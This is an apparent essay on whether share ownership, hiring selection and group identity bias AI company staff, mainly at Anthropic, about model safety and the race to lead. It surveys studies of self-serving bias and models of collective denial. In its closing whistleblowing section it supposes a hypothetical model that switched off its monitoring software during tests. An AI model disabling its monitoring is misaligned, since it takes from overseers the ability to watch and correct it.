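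An AI company could easily require its researchers to write down the best case against release, but there are two reasons to expect only a limited benefit. First, Stark and Milyavsky found that listing weaknesses reduced the bias in predictions but not in views of fairness. Whether a model is "safe enough" is partly a prediction and partly a view about how much risk is acceptable, so the exercise might correct only the prediction. Second, they report that the technique did not work when other researchers tried it on practising lawyers with real cases. Those researchers suspected that people resist correction more when they have more invested in the outcome.

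### Working for one side

Students in a mock lawsuit have to argue with an opponent, which may bias them even without money. Moore and colleagues tried to separate the effect of pay from the effect of working for someone.

One study tested 139 auditors from one of America's four largest accounting firms. Auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of people who rely on them, but the company pays the auditors. Each participant read five difficult cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who imagined working for the investor. They also valued the companies slightly more favourably, though chance could explain that difference.

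An effect of eight percentage points is modest, but the manipulation was very weak. Nobody had really hired these auditors, and they did not have to justify their answers to anyone. They were also on their guard, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a criminal conviction.

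A committee would not necessarily correct such a bias, because voting cancels out errors that point in different directions but can magnify an error that everyone shares. If five auditors voted independently and each had a 21 per cent chance of approving, a majority would approve about 7 per cent of the time. If each had a 29 per cent chance, a majority would approve 15 per cent of the time.

The next experiment used real money and 112 members of the public, in groups of four. In each group, a buyer and a seller bargained over an invented company, each advised by an agent. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenters a valuation. The experimenters asked them to be as impartial as they could and offered an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of a valuation by a panel of professors, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million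 on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

The agents' pay made no clear difference to these private valuations. Some received a flat $9, some received less but shared in their client's gains, and some hoped for a bonus of up to $10 that the client could choose to give them. Even the agents on a flat fee leaned towards their client. Moore and colleagues suggest that pay may not change beliefs because people who exaggerate for money can tell themselves that the money was the reason, while people who exaggerate for no obvious reward may find it easier to decide that they meant what they said.

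This result is some evidence against the view that shares are the main problem at AI companies, but it is weak evidence that money does not matter. The experiment had only 56 agents, spread over six combinations of role and pay, so it could have missed a sizeable effect. The sums were also tiny. The result is much better evidence that bias can arise without a financial stake, and it suggests that a safety researcher on a flat salary would still tend to favour the company's view.

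A third experiment, with another 112 people, varied how well agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them, and some spent a few minutes chatting with them about their home towns and hobbies. All agents received a flat fee. Sellers' agents again gave higher private valuations than buyers' agents ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). Getting to know the client made no significant difference.

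The agents knew they were biased but underestimated how much. In the second experiment, the buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. In the third, 57 per cent of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25 per cent were. An AI researcher who tries to correct for the bias from owning shares has probably corrected too little.

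### Choosing to believe that a job is safe

Fear is unpleasant, which gives people in danger another reason to view their situation hopefully. Akerlof and Dickens (1982) built an economic model around this idea in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance*. They assume that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, have some control over their beliefs, and keep a belief once they have adopted it. In the model, workers take jobs in a hazardous industry before any safety equipment is available, and each decides whether to buy it when it later comes on the market.

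A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the model works. The job carries a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would cost the worker $10,000, so her expected loss is $1,000. The equipment will cost $600 and prevent the accident. Until it arrives, she lives with fear, which costs her the equivalent of $700 if she believes the risk is 10 per cent and proportionately less if she believes it is smaller. She will buy the equipment only if she believes the risk is at least 6 per cent, which would make it worth $600.

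| Risk she believes in | Cost of fear | Cost of equipment | Expected loss from accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent (the truth) | $700 | $600 | $0 | $1,300 |
| 6 per cent | $420 | $600 | $0 | $1,020 |
| Zero | $0 | $0 (does not buy) | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The worker does best by believing the job is perfectly safe. When safety equipment goes on sale for $600, she turns it down because she no longer believes in the danger. A new recruit with the same information, who has not spent years calming his fears, would buy it.

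In this model, people deceive themselves less when fear costs less or mistakes cost more. If full fear cost only $500, the three totals would be $1,100, $900 and $1,000. The worker would choose to believe in a 6 per cent risk, which is too low but still enough to make her buy the equipment. If full fear cost $700 but the accident would cost $20,000, believing in a 3 per cent risk would be enough to make her buy it, and her total would be $810, compared with $2,000 if she denied the danger altogether.

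The scale of the possible harm from AI does not by itself give an engineer much reason to face the risk. A factory worker who accepts that her job is dangerous can protect herself with safety equipment, whatever anyone else does, but an AI engineer's accurate belief protects her only if it changes what the company does. Suppose a release brings a 5 per cent risk of death, and she values her life at $12 million. Her expected loss is $600,000. If her objection has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping the release, knowing the truth is worth only $600 to her, and she may have to live with the fear for years. For a head of safety with a 1 in 10 chance of stopping it, the truth is worth $60,000. The model therefore predicts the most denial among staff with the least influence, and less among the people who make the decisions.

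### Does paying for accuracy help?

In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) tested whether people deceive themselves less when mistakes cost them more. In his experiment, 145 Oxford students looked at charts of past wheat prices and predicted a later price. Half were "farmers", who received more money if the price turned out high, and the rest were "bakers", who received more if it turned out low. Everyone also earned a bonus for accuracy. The students had no opponent to argue with or client to please, and the price didn't reflect on their abilities, so only the money gave the two groups a reason to disagree.

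The farmers predicted higher prices than the bakers, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. The experiment probably understated the bias, because a cautious farmer had a reason to predict a low price, so that he would earn the accuracy bonus if his wheat sold for little.

Mayraz then raised the maximum accuracy bonus from £1 to £5 in some sessions. If people weigh the comfort of a belief against what they lose by being wrong, as in Akerlof and Dickens's model, the bias should have shrunk, but it did not. In a leading later model of the same type, people choose the beliefs that make them happiest overall. That model implied that the bias should fall to a fifth of its size, and the data did not fit that prediction. Stark and Milyavsky cite a similar result from a simulated criminal trial, in which the chance to earn €100 for correctly predicting the ruling did not reduce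 bias among students playing prosecutors or defence lawyers.

Mayraz's 2013 version of *Wishful Thinking* proposes a different model, in which wanting something to be true makes it seem more likely before the person has thought about any decision. For someone judging whether an AI model is safe, the formula becomes:

odds with a stake = odds without a stake × *e*^(*ψ* × *d*)

Here *d* is how much better off she is if the model is safe than if it is not, measured in satisfaction rather than money, and *ψ* is her degree of optimism, which is zero for a realist and negative for a pessimist. Suppose that without a stake she would put the odds of safety at 4 to 1, a 20 per cent chance of danger, and that her stake doubles those odds to 8 to 1. Her estimate of the chance of danger then falls to 11 per cent. If the evidence pointed to a 1 per cent chance, the same stake would reduce her estimate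 to about 0.5 per cent, which could still change the decision if the company's limit were 0.7 per cent.

The formula does not include the consequences of being wrong, so a chief executive deciding the fate of a company would be as prone to the bias as a student guessing the price of wheat. The bias does depend heavily on uncertainty. When someone's forecasts follow a bell curve, the model implies that the bias grows with the square of the curve's width, so a person who is twice as uncertain shifts her forecast four times as far. In the experiment, the bias was larger for charts that the students found hard to predict. Students who were generally more confident in their predictions were also more biased, which makes it unlikely that they were just picking the number they liked.

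In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues tested the effect of fear on belief more directly, in four experiments with 1,116 people. Participants had to identify visual patterns, some of which meant they might receive an electric shock or lose money. They were worse at recognising the threatening patterns, especially when the images were ambiguous. Higher pay for accuracy reduced the bias, but only in tasks where more effort improved accuracy.

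This may explain why Mayraz's bonus had no effect, since studying a price chart more closely does not reveal next month's price. With some AI safety questions, such as whether a model writes working attack code, researchers can find the answer by running more tests, so rewarding accuracy may help. They can learn much less through effort about whether a much more capable successor would turn against its makers, so rewarding accuracy would probably help less there.

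### What the mortgage bankers did with their own homes

Laboratory stakes are small, and people might think more clearly when their savings depend on it. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) studied bankers whose own savings were at stake. They worked in securitisation, the business of bundling home loans into securities and selling them to investors. Many of the loans bundled before the 2008 financial crisis later failed. Either the bankers believed that house prices would hold up, or they saw the crash coming and took their bonuses anyway.

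To find out, Cheng and his co-authors used public records to trace how 400 mid-level managers in securitisation bought and sold their own homes. For comparison, they did the same for 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

On average, the managers did not act as if they expected a crash, which would have meant selling their homes, moving somewhere cheaper or at least putting off buying. They sold no earlier than the other groups. If anything, they took on more housing between 2004 and 2006, by buying second homes or moving to more expensive homes, and their property then performed worse. The second homes are the best evidence that they did not foresee the crash, because a banker who did might stay in the family house for the sake of the children's school but would be unlikely to buy a holiday home.

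Most of these managers seem to have believed in the housing market, which counts against the idea that they sold investors something they expected to collapse. They may still have known that particular loans were bad and assumed that rising prices would cover the losses. The study does not show that bonuses caused their optimism. People who were already hopeful about housing may have been more likely to go into the business, and colleagues may have reassured one another.

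Equity also gives staff less incentive to prevent accidents if they sincerely believe the risk is low. These managers had their own money in housing, but this did not make them careful, because they did not think they were taking much risk.

Anthropic's staff also sold fewer shares than they could have in the 2026 tender offer, but this is weak evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent could still sensibly wait for a better price. A closer equivalent to the bankers' homes would be whether staff save for retirement or pay for things that will be worth having only if the next twenty years go well.

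### Do these findings apply to AI staff?

The people in these studies were students, members of the public, auditors and bankers, but there are good reasons to expect a similar bias among staff at AI companies. Evidence about AI risk is often ambiguous, and ambiguity increased the bias in both Mayraz's experiment and Engelmann's. AI staff also know which side they are on before they see the evidence, and many of them have worked for that side for years.

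Expertise does not seem to offer much protection. Stark and Milyavsky describe a study of 2,000 civil trials in California, in which 61 per cent of plaintiffs and 24 per cent of defendants mistakenly turned down a settlement and went to trial. Their lawyers' years of experience made no difference to the error rate, even though lawyers eventually learn the verdict in every case they take to trial. In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), only people playing roles in which they had long experience were too optimistic about the result. AI researchers get much less feedback than trial lawyers on the question that matters most, the risk of a catastrophe, because the absence of one so far is compatible with a risk of 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

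The experiments show fairly well which way a stake biases people, but they provide very little evidence of how large the bias would be with millions of dollars at stake. An employee with $10 million in shares has about a million times as much at stake as the agents in Moore's experiment, but it would be unreasonable to multiply the effect by a million, partly because satisfaction rises much more slowly than wealth. Mayraz ran two sessions with half the usual stakes and found about half the bias, but he had too little data to rule out that the size of the stakes made no difference.

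A product manager's shares and role both favour release, but some staff may have roles that bias them against it. A company may employ a researcher to find dangerous behaviour in its models, and her reputation grows when she finds some. If working for a side matters as much as Moore and colleagues think, she may see danger where a neutral expert would not. Her shares would then bias her in the opposite direction from her role, and she could not tell which effect was stronger.

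People without shares also want AI to be safe, so wishful thinking could lead outside reviewers or the public to underestimate the danger too. Participants in Engelmann's experiments missed threatening patterns simply because they did not want a shock. Shares add to a bias that most people probably already have, so removing them would not eliminate it.

The most obvious objection is that AI staff do not seem to be in denial, whereas Akerlof and Dickens's workers would have told everyone that the factory was safe. Anthropic warned its investors about existential risk, and many of its early employees joined because they feared it. But someone can accept that AI in general is very dangerous and still be biased about narrower questions, such as whether a particular model is ready, whether rivals would be more reckless, or how much a halt would reduce the risk. The last of these is particularly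 open to bias, because nobody can measure it and an employee who thinks a halt would barely reduce the risk can stay in her job without giving up her fears about AI.

The belief could also be correct. Self-serving bias makes an employee's testimony for a convenient conclusion less trustworthy, but it does not make the conclusion false, and the arguments about rivals have to be judged on the evidence. It would be fair to give less weight to an employee's confidence, but there is much less reason to discount facts that an outsider can check.

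A direct test on AI staff would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could give employees of several companies the same anonymous test results for a model, tell half of them that the model was their own company's and the rest that it was a rival's, and ask how dangerous it looked. A gap between the two groups would show a bias towards the employer, but not whether it came from owning shares or from loyalty. To isolate the effect of the shares, researchers could compare people's judgements shortly before and after they were free to sell. Comparing staff who had sold with staff who had not would be less reliable, because the most optimistic employees would probably keep their shares. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages on dates that have little to do with how safe its models are, so the coming year is an unusually good time to make the before-and-after comparison.

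## Who joins, who stays and how a workforce comes to agree

A company's staff can favour continuing its work even if each of them weighs the evidence fairly, because people choose where they work. Those who think a product is worthless or dangerous mostly apply elsewhere, and some who come to think so after joining leave. The people who remain spend years hearing one another's arguments, which can bring their views even closer together.

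### Who accepts the offer

Pay in shares attracts people who expect the shares to rise. For example, two equally good engineers might each have to choose between a $150,000 signing bonus from a bank and AI company stock that is worth $100,000 today and vests after four years. One expects the share price to grow by 25 per cent a year, so to her the stock is worth about $244,000. The other expects the price to halve, so she joins the bank, and the AI company's staff don't hear her doubts.

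Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, examined whether attracting optimists could explain why some American firms in the late 1990s gave options to ordinary staff as well as executives. They compared this explanation with two others, that options make people work harder and that options stop them leaving. The hard-work explanation failed badly, because a middle manager can do little to move the share price, and the compensation he would need for bearing the risk was several orders of magnitude larger than the cost to him of the extra effort. Attracting optimists fitted much better. A somewhat cautious employee who expected the stock to rise by about 25 per cent a year would have preferred the packages on offer to a cash salary that cost the employer the same.

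Optimism does not fully explain the practice, though. *Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation* points out that hopeful employees can usually buy their employer's shares on the stock market. A firm gains from their optimism only if they overvalue the company and prefer the options it grants to the shares anyone can buy. Until November 2026 an ordinary engineer could not buy Anthropic's shares on an exchange, so working there was one of the few ways to own them. Now she can work at a bank and buy the stock, so share grants should have less effect on who joins.

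People can also be optimistic about a company's share price without being optimistic about safety. Someone who thinks AI will transform the economy has reason to expect both a soaring share price and a disaster. Offering staff shares therefore probably selects for people who expect AI to be powerful, whether or not that frightens them.

People who are frightened of AI must also choose whether to try to reduce the danger from inside a company or refuse to contribute to it. Suppose that one more researcher joining a company makes no difference to the danger, and that 1,000 equally able people try to estimate the effect. Half guess that joining would help and do so, while the other half guess that it would do harm and stay away. Everyone who joined believes that the work does good, and their average estimate of its benefit is too high, although nobody reasoned badly. Their agreement is very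 weak evidence that the work does good, because people who disagreed would not have joined.

Departures can have the same effect. Suppose a company has a constant staff of 1,000, of whom 300 favour a halt. Each year, 20 per cent of those who favour a halt leave, compared with 10 per cent of their colleagues, and one in ten of the replacements favours a halt. After three years, about 184 staff would favour a halt. Support would have fallen from 30 to 18 per cent although nobody had changed their mind.

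Vesting slows this down, because unvested shares give doubters as well as enthusiasts a reason to stay. Oyer and Schaefer found that their data were also consistent with firms using options to retain staff.

In a company that grows as fast as Anthropic, hiring matters much more than departures. Vendrov (2026) recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* that about forty people were in the office when he started in late 2022. Even if all of them still worked at the company, they would make up less than 1 per cent of its staff.

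Anthropic tried to choose recruits who shared its concerns. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that candidates had to pass a "culture interview", even for back-office jobs. One hiring manager described it in a text message as "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". Vendrov remembers a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity. He could not tell whether the job depended on his answer, and he said yes.

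Such questions probably put off people who only want to get rich, which should make conflicts of interest less severe. They may also put off people who doubt that the company is good for the world. An interviewer looking for colleagues who care about the mission will find it hard to distinguish a candidate who doesn't care from one who cares but thinks the company is mistaken.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

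In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and the American public many of the same questions about the future of AI. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that 91 per cent of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. More than half of responding staff, but only 5 per cent of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then.

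The two samples differed in ways that could affect the gap. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the full report, says that 1,334 employees answered an internal poll, while the 10,980 members of the public came from an opt-in online panel. The public could answer "don't know", and the analysis excluded those answers, whereas staff could only skip a question. The staff who responded were about a quarter of the 5,300 employees Anthropic had by its listing. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gave a figure of 3,500 employees in October, which would make them nearly two-fifths. If the keenest staff were the most likely to respond, 91 per cent is too high, but only a very lopsided response would close a gap of 52 points.

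The survey question was about what AI will be technically able to do, so the answers do not show whether staff think it will be safe, and the 91 per cent figure is not a measure of complacency. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that many people building AI worry that it could severely damage or destroy humanity. They may find the prospect of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 alarming.

The survey also does not separate bias, selection and knowledge, any of which could have produced the gap. Staff own shares that will be worth more if AI advances quickly, which gives them a motive to believe that it will. Selection alone could also raise the share who expect a Nobel-level discovery from 39 per cent to 91 per cent, but only if people who expect one were about sixteen times as likely to end up at Anthropic as people who do not. Such strong selection is more plausible than it may seem, since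 someone who thinks AI is overrated has little reason to apply to an AI company.

Staff may also know more than the public. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) worked six hours there for every hour employees worked. They also tracked individual employees and found that each produced more after adopting new AI tools. People who saw this had evidence that most of the public lacked. According to 박, Sacher and colleagues lean towards this kind of explanation. Staff and the public had similar views of what AI can do today, and in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The researchers infer that the two groups have had different experiences of AI and probably don't hold different theories of the economy.

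Working close to the technology does not raise everyone's estimates, however. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. On average, respondents estimated that AI had doubled it by March 2026, but METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. METR suspects that its staff had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. This suggests that some kinds of inside knowledge make people more sceptical, although METR may also attract sceptics.

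If Anthropic asked recruits the same questions on their first day and a year later, it could at least distinguish the views they arrived with from those they acquired at work.

### Becoming an insider

The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton argue that a job can become part of who someone thinks she is. An employee who sees herself as an insider feels worse than an outsider would when she falls short of the group's ideals, so she needs less pay and supervision to work hard. If this is right, a researcher who had sold all her shares might still find it painful to recommend stopping her colleagues' project.

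How this influences her depends on the group's ideals. Ignoring a warning is disloyal in a group that prides itself on caution, but slowing down may be disloyal in one that prides itself on getting to powerful AI before less responsible people do.

Reports about Anthropic describe both ideals. The *Post*, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the company, reported that staff call themselves Ants and feel they share a mission to safeguard humanity. An employee who left in 2026 described a common attitude there as "we're going to be the responsible ones", which implied that acquiring more power was responsible too.

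Vendrov wrote from memory about a junior job he held from October 2022 to May 2023, and he warns readers not to take his account as a description of the company in general. At one lunch, someone said that they were all there because they were worried about "x-risk", meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the subject changed. Nobody had forbidden disagreement, but the teammate had learned what he was supposed to think, and in this case the group was pressing him to worry more.

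On another occasion the company surprised staff with an all-you-can-eat sushi dinner. A co-founder, who would have preferred rice and beans, complained the next day that it set the wrong tone. A group identity like that could make people less willing to let money sway them, if it lasts once large sums are at stake.

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, also economists, add that people protect a belief about themselves in which they have invested heavily, as they would any valuable asset. An engineer who turned down other careers and told her family she was helping to save the world has more to lose by changing her mind than one who came for the salary. If so, the earliest staff may be both the most worried about AI and the most reluctant to conclude that their company is making things worse.

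Vendrov began to doubt the company's approach within weeks, but he set his doubts aside because his colleagues were brilliant and its leaders responded well to criticism. By December he felt that the company was not doing what mattered. He could not win any of the arguments, and he resolved to work harder and find stronger evidence. He could have been talking himself out of a correct judgement or, equally, reasonably deferring to colleagues who knew more, and the two would have felt much the same to him.

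Anthropic has since grown past 5,000 employees and has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture, according to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company who spoke to Nolan. A company spokesperson told her that Anthropic remains true to its vision. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, spends up to 40 per cent of his time on culture. He writes essays and long memos for the staff and speaks to all of them twice a month.

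This probably helps spread concern about safety among thousands of recruits who did not arrive with it, but it also makes their opinions less independent. If 5,000 people agreed that the company was right to carry on, their agreement would be impressive if each had reached that conclusion alone, but would count for little more than one opinion if most had taken the argument from the same essays. According to the *Post*, staff treat it as obvious that AI which surpasses humans is inevitable. Anyone who accepts this will tend to assume that a halt by one company could change who builds such an AI, but not whether it is built.

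Some of the people best placed to challenge such beliefs have become more distant. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely to get everyone killed. A worried researcher whose friends hold that view is probably less likely to apply than she would have been in 2022.

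### Why denial can spread

Shared optimism can arise even without pressure from colleagues or charismatic leaders. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, builds a model in which everyone in a group receives the same news about a joint project and nobody learns anything from watching the others. Each person first either accepts the news or finds a way not to think about it. She then decides whether to keep working, and lives for a while with her hopes or fears until the result arrives. Her final payoff is

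θ[αe + (1−α)ē]

where θ is the true value of the project, e is her own effort (1 if she carries on, 0 if she stops), ē is the average effort of the others, and α is the share of her fate that depends on her own choice.

In a harmful project with θ = −1 and α = 0.1, an employee ends up with −1 if everyone carries on and −0.9 if she alone stops. If she faces the truth, she gains very little by acting on it and must live with the dread of what is coming. If she can persuade herself that the news was good, she can look forward to success in the meantime.

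If the others stop and she stops too, there is no harm, and she has nothing to dread in the truth. Carrying on would only cause 0.1 of harm that she could easily have avoided.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects whether she denies the bad news. Suppose a good project would have been worth +1 to her, and her feelings while she waits matter 0.15 times as much as the result. If she denies the news, she loses 0.1 from harm she could have averted and another 0.1 from the work itself and the strain of keeping the news out of her mind. She forms her hopes before she sees what the others do.

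| What the others do | Outcome she expects if she faces the truth | Outcome she hopes for in denial | Value of feeling better | Cost of denial | Net gain from denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | −0.9 | +1 | 0.285 | 0.2 | +0.085 |
| Stop | 0 | +1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | −0.05 |

Given the same evidence, a person prefers to deny or face the truth according to what the rest of the group does. Either denial or realism can therefore last, and an outsider could not predict which from the evidence alone. The first person to face the truth is worst off, because she takes on all of the dread and can prevent almost none of the harm.

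In this example, greater danger makes denial more tempting. If the project is ten times as harmful, a realist among deniers expects −9, and denial improves her feelings by 1.5 against a loss of 1.1. Bénabou shows that very bad news can also shake people out of denial, but only if their own choices matter enough. If α rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in the original example, denial no longer benefits her, whatever the others do. As in Akerlof and Dickens's model, staff with little influence are the most prone to denial.

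The effect reverses when the project would still do some good despite the bad news. Colleagues who keep working out of excessive optimism then benefit an employee, so she has less to fear from the truth and accepts it more easily. Bénabou calls this beneficial optimism "group morale". He warns that a can-do attitude that helps a young firm get started can become dangerous once the firm takes on ventures with a severe downside.

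Few people can deceive themselves completely, and in Bénabou's main version they know their own tendency to ignore bad news and discount their optimism accordingly. Realism and denial can then both persist, for some strengths of feeling, only if

(1−q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1−α)(−θ_L)

where q is the chance of good news beforehand, and θ_H and θ_L are the project's values after good and bad news. With the values of +1 and −1 used above, q has to be more than 55 per cent. Shared denial is thus a particular danger for projects that will probably go well but might go terribly. Bénabou's own list of such projects begins with new and complex technologies.

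Denial is also more likely when how people fare depends heavily on what their colleagues do and they cannot easily get out. Shares in the company create this kind of dependence, as do skills that are useless elsewhere. At the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, staff had on average 58 per cent of their pension savings in company stock. Most never sold it, though they could have done so at almost any time. Many of Anthropic's staff cannot yet sell most of their shares in the company.

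In the model, leaders' choices affect their subordinates much more than the other way round. When a chief executive ignores bad news, employees have more to dread and so more reason to ignore it too. If the chief executive faces the news and acts on it, they have less to dread and can face it too. Bénabou concludes that both realism and denial spread from leaders to subordinates, without anyone having to tell employees what to believe.

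The evidence for all this is thin. When Bénabou wrote, nobody had formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm, and he relied on case studies and official inquiries, such as the one into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. AI companies also don't fit the model perfectly. A catastrophe would strike people outside the companies too, and they have even less influence over it than most staff do, so under the model the public also has a strong motive for denial.

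In a 2022 memo that the *Post* quotes, Anthropic's leader, Amodei, put the chance that artificial general intelligence would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30 per cent. If his staff share a delusion, it is more likely to be about whether their work makes that outcome less probable than about whether the danger exists.

### Whether others would be worse

The usual argument is that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that a careful company should stay in the lead because the others would be worse. Amodei defended a version of this argument in October 2026, in a reply to Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies and had listed nine of Anthropic's actions that seemed at odds with its professed caution. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply. Amodei said that many of the actions followed from the company's "race to the top" strategy of setting rivals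 an example. He said he had repeatedly learned that this works far better from the frontier.

Extending Bénabou's formula from employees to companies shows what the argument needs. Let θ be −1 again, and give the careful company an α of 0.1. If it stops and its rivals carry on, the harm is 0.9. If it carries on too, it adds 0.1. A small harm is still a harm, so the company can't justify carrying on just by saying that stopping would make hardly any difference. To justify it, the company must also make its rivals less harmful than they would otherwise have been.

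With these numbers, the careful company has to reduce the harm its rivals do by more than a ninth, or about 11 per cent. If rivals copied its safeguards and became 20 per cent less harmful, the total would fall from 0.9 to 0.82. If they became only 5 per cent less harmful, the total would rise to 0.955, and the company would have done better to stop. If its competition made them hurry and become 5 per cent more harmful, the total would be 1.045.

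A good effect on rivals would still not show that the company needs to be in the lead. It might achieve most of the same effect from third place, with less pressure on everyone to go faster. If the benefit is supposed to come from the lead itself, the company must be willing to use that lead up. A company two months ahead can do about two months of extra testing before a rival catches up, but the lead doesn't improve safety unless the company uses that time.

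Amodei's best evidence is Anthropic's part in passing SB 53, a California law on the safety of advanced AI, when regulation was politically unpopular. A law binds rivals whether or not they admire the company that supported it. He also cited strict filters against biological weapons, the delayed release of its Mythos model and the gift of 5 per cent of the company's stock. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot by taking these measures, but thinks that other legitimate considerations compelled it to act in several cases.

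Calvin's list supports the opposite view. It includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, the decision to drop the commitment to pause, and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei regards the spending as ordinary business and defends the policy change as necessary flexibility, but accepts that the company could have handled some of the other matters better.

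Comparing the two lists cannot settle the question, because both record what Anthropic did. The argument depends on what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies would have done without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. Anthropic's staff are in a particularly poor position to guess. They see their own safeguards every day, but they do not see engineers at a rival rushing out a product because Claude has just improved. Some of what they know about rivals comes from colleagues who left those companies in dismay, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Those colleagues may be right, but staff hear less from people who were content at OpenAI, because those people stayed there.

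Employees of every leading company can believe that the others would be worse. If the staff of three companies each think theirs is the most careful, at least two of the three groups are wrong, and each company will have recruited people who found its version of the argument convincing. Staff can also read almost any news as support for the argument. They can take a rival's reckless behavior as a reason to stay ahead of it, and a rival's new safeguard as evidence that the race to the top is working.

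An employee who wanted to hold the argument for leading honestly could write down in advance what would make her give it up. She might decide that it had failed if rivals spent a year copying the company's products but none of its safeguards, or if the company gained a clear lead and used none of it to be more careful. She could also check whether Anthropic keeps the promise Amodei made on the day of the listing, that it would pace its training and deployment, taking "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. That promise is easy to keep while the company is well ahead, but it conflicts with the argument for leading as soon as a less careful rival is about to overtake.

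## Reporting a concern or resigning: the costs and the protections

An employee may conclude that her company is making a mistake, regardless of her colleagues' views or the value of her shares. For example, a hypothetical researcher who tests models before release finds that a new model switched off its monitoring software in a few test runs. Her managers still plan to release it in three weeks. She earns $400,000 a year and owns $3 million in vested shares, and another $2 million will vest if she stays. She can say nothing, raise the problem inside the company, take it to someone outside, or resign. If she resigns, she must also decide whether to speak publicly afterwards.

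### Staying silent

An employee who stays silent loses nothing at first, and she can hope that a colleague will speak instead. If 50 people have seen the results and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of going public, the chance that nobody does is 61 per cent (0.99 to the power of 50). The absence of whistleblowers at an AI company is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Speaking out could also reduce the value of her shares. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, from 1996 to 2004. Share prices fell by about 20 per cent on average in the two days around a fraud's exposure. A fall of that size would cost the researcher $1 million if she kept all her shares.

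Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether companies that misreport their finances give ordinary staff more stock options, and whether fewer whistleblowers then come forward. Their sample came from shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2011. It included 784 cases at 663 firms, with 1,243 years of alleged violations, according to AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016). They compared these firms with every other firm in a standard database of executive pay.

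CFO magazine reported that, from the start of the misreporting until its discovery, the accused firms granted ordinary staff options averaging 2.49 per cent of their shares, against 1.62 per cent at the other firms. The accused firms also granted more in that period than in years without violations, so the gap does not just reflect the kind of firm that misreports. During the violation period, accused firms with an employee whistleblower granted 1.37 per cent, while those without one granted 2.44 per cent, or 78 per cent more.

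Rajgopal concluded that even a small increase in share-based pay can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing. That goes further than the evidence, because the options were not assigned at random. In a published discussion of the paper, Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and asked for more research to rule out other explanations. A firm with an inflated share price may be hiring quickly and paying recruits in options for reasons unrelated to whistleblowing. Big firms also have more people who could speak up, and if they grant options over a smaller percentage of their shares, the raw averages would show the same pattern even if options had no effect on reporting. On the other hand, every accused firm ended up in court, so the study leaves out any fraud that staff helped to hide permanently.

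The study's theory can apply even if the companies have no bad intentions. Anthropic and OpenAI may grant shares purely to attract and keep good people, but a researcher who holds shares would still lose money if a warning lowered the share price.

Equity could in principle encourage whistleblowing, since shareholders have a reason to stop a fraud before it ruins the company. Dyck and colleagues tested this by counting staff with large option holdings among the people who should want to expose fraud, and found no support for it. But they defined "large" as an average of more than $6,699 per employee, which is tiny by the standards of AI companies.

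### Telling someone inside the company

The researcher probably risks least by going to her manager. She may be wrong, for example because the monitoring software was faulty, and a colleague could quickly tell her so. If she is right and the company fixes the model, nobody outside the company need ever know. Dyck and colleagues point out that frauds stopped early never enter the public record. Research on public whistleblowers therefore can't show how often raising a concern internally works.

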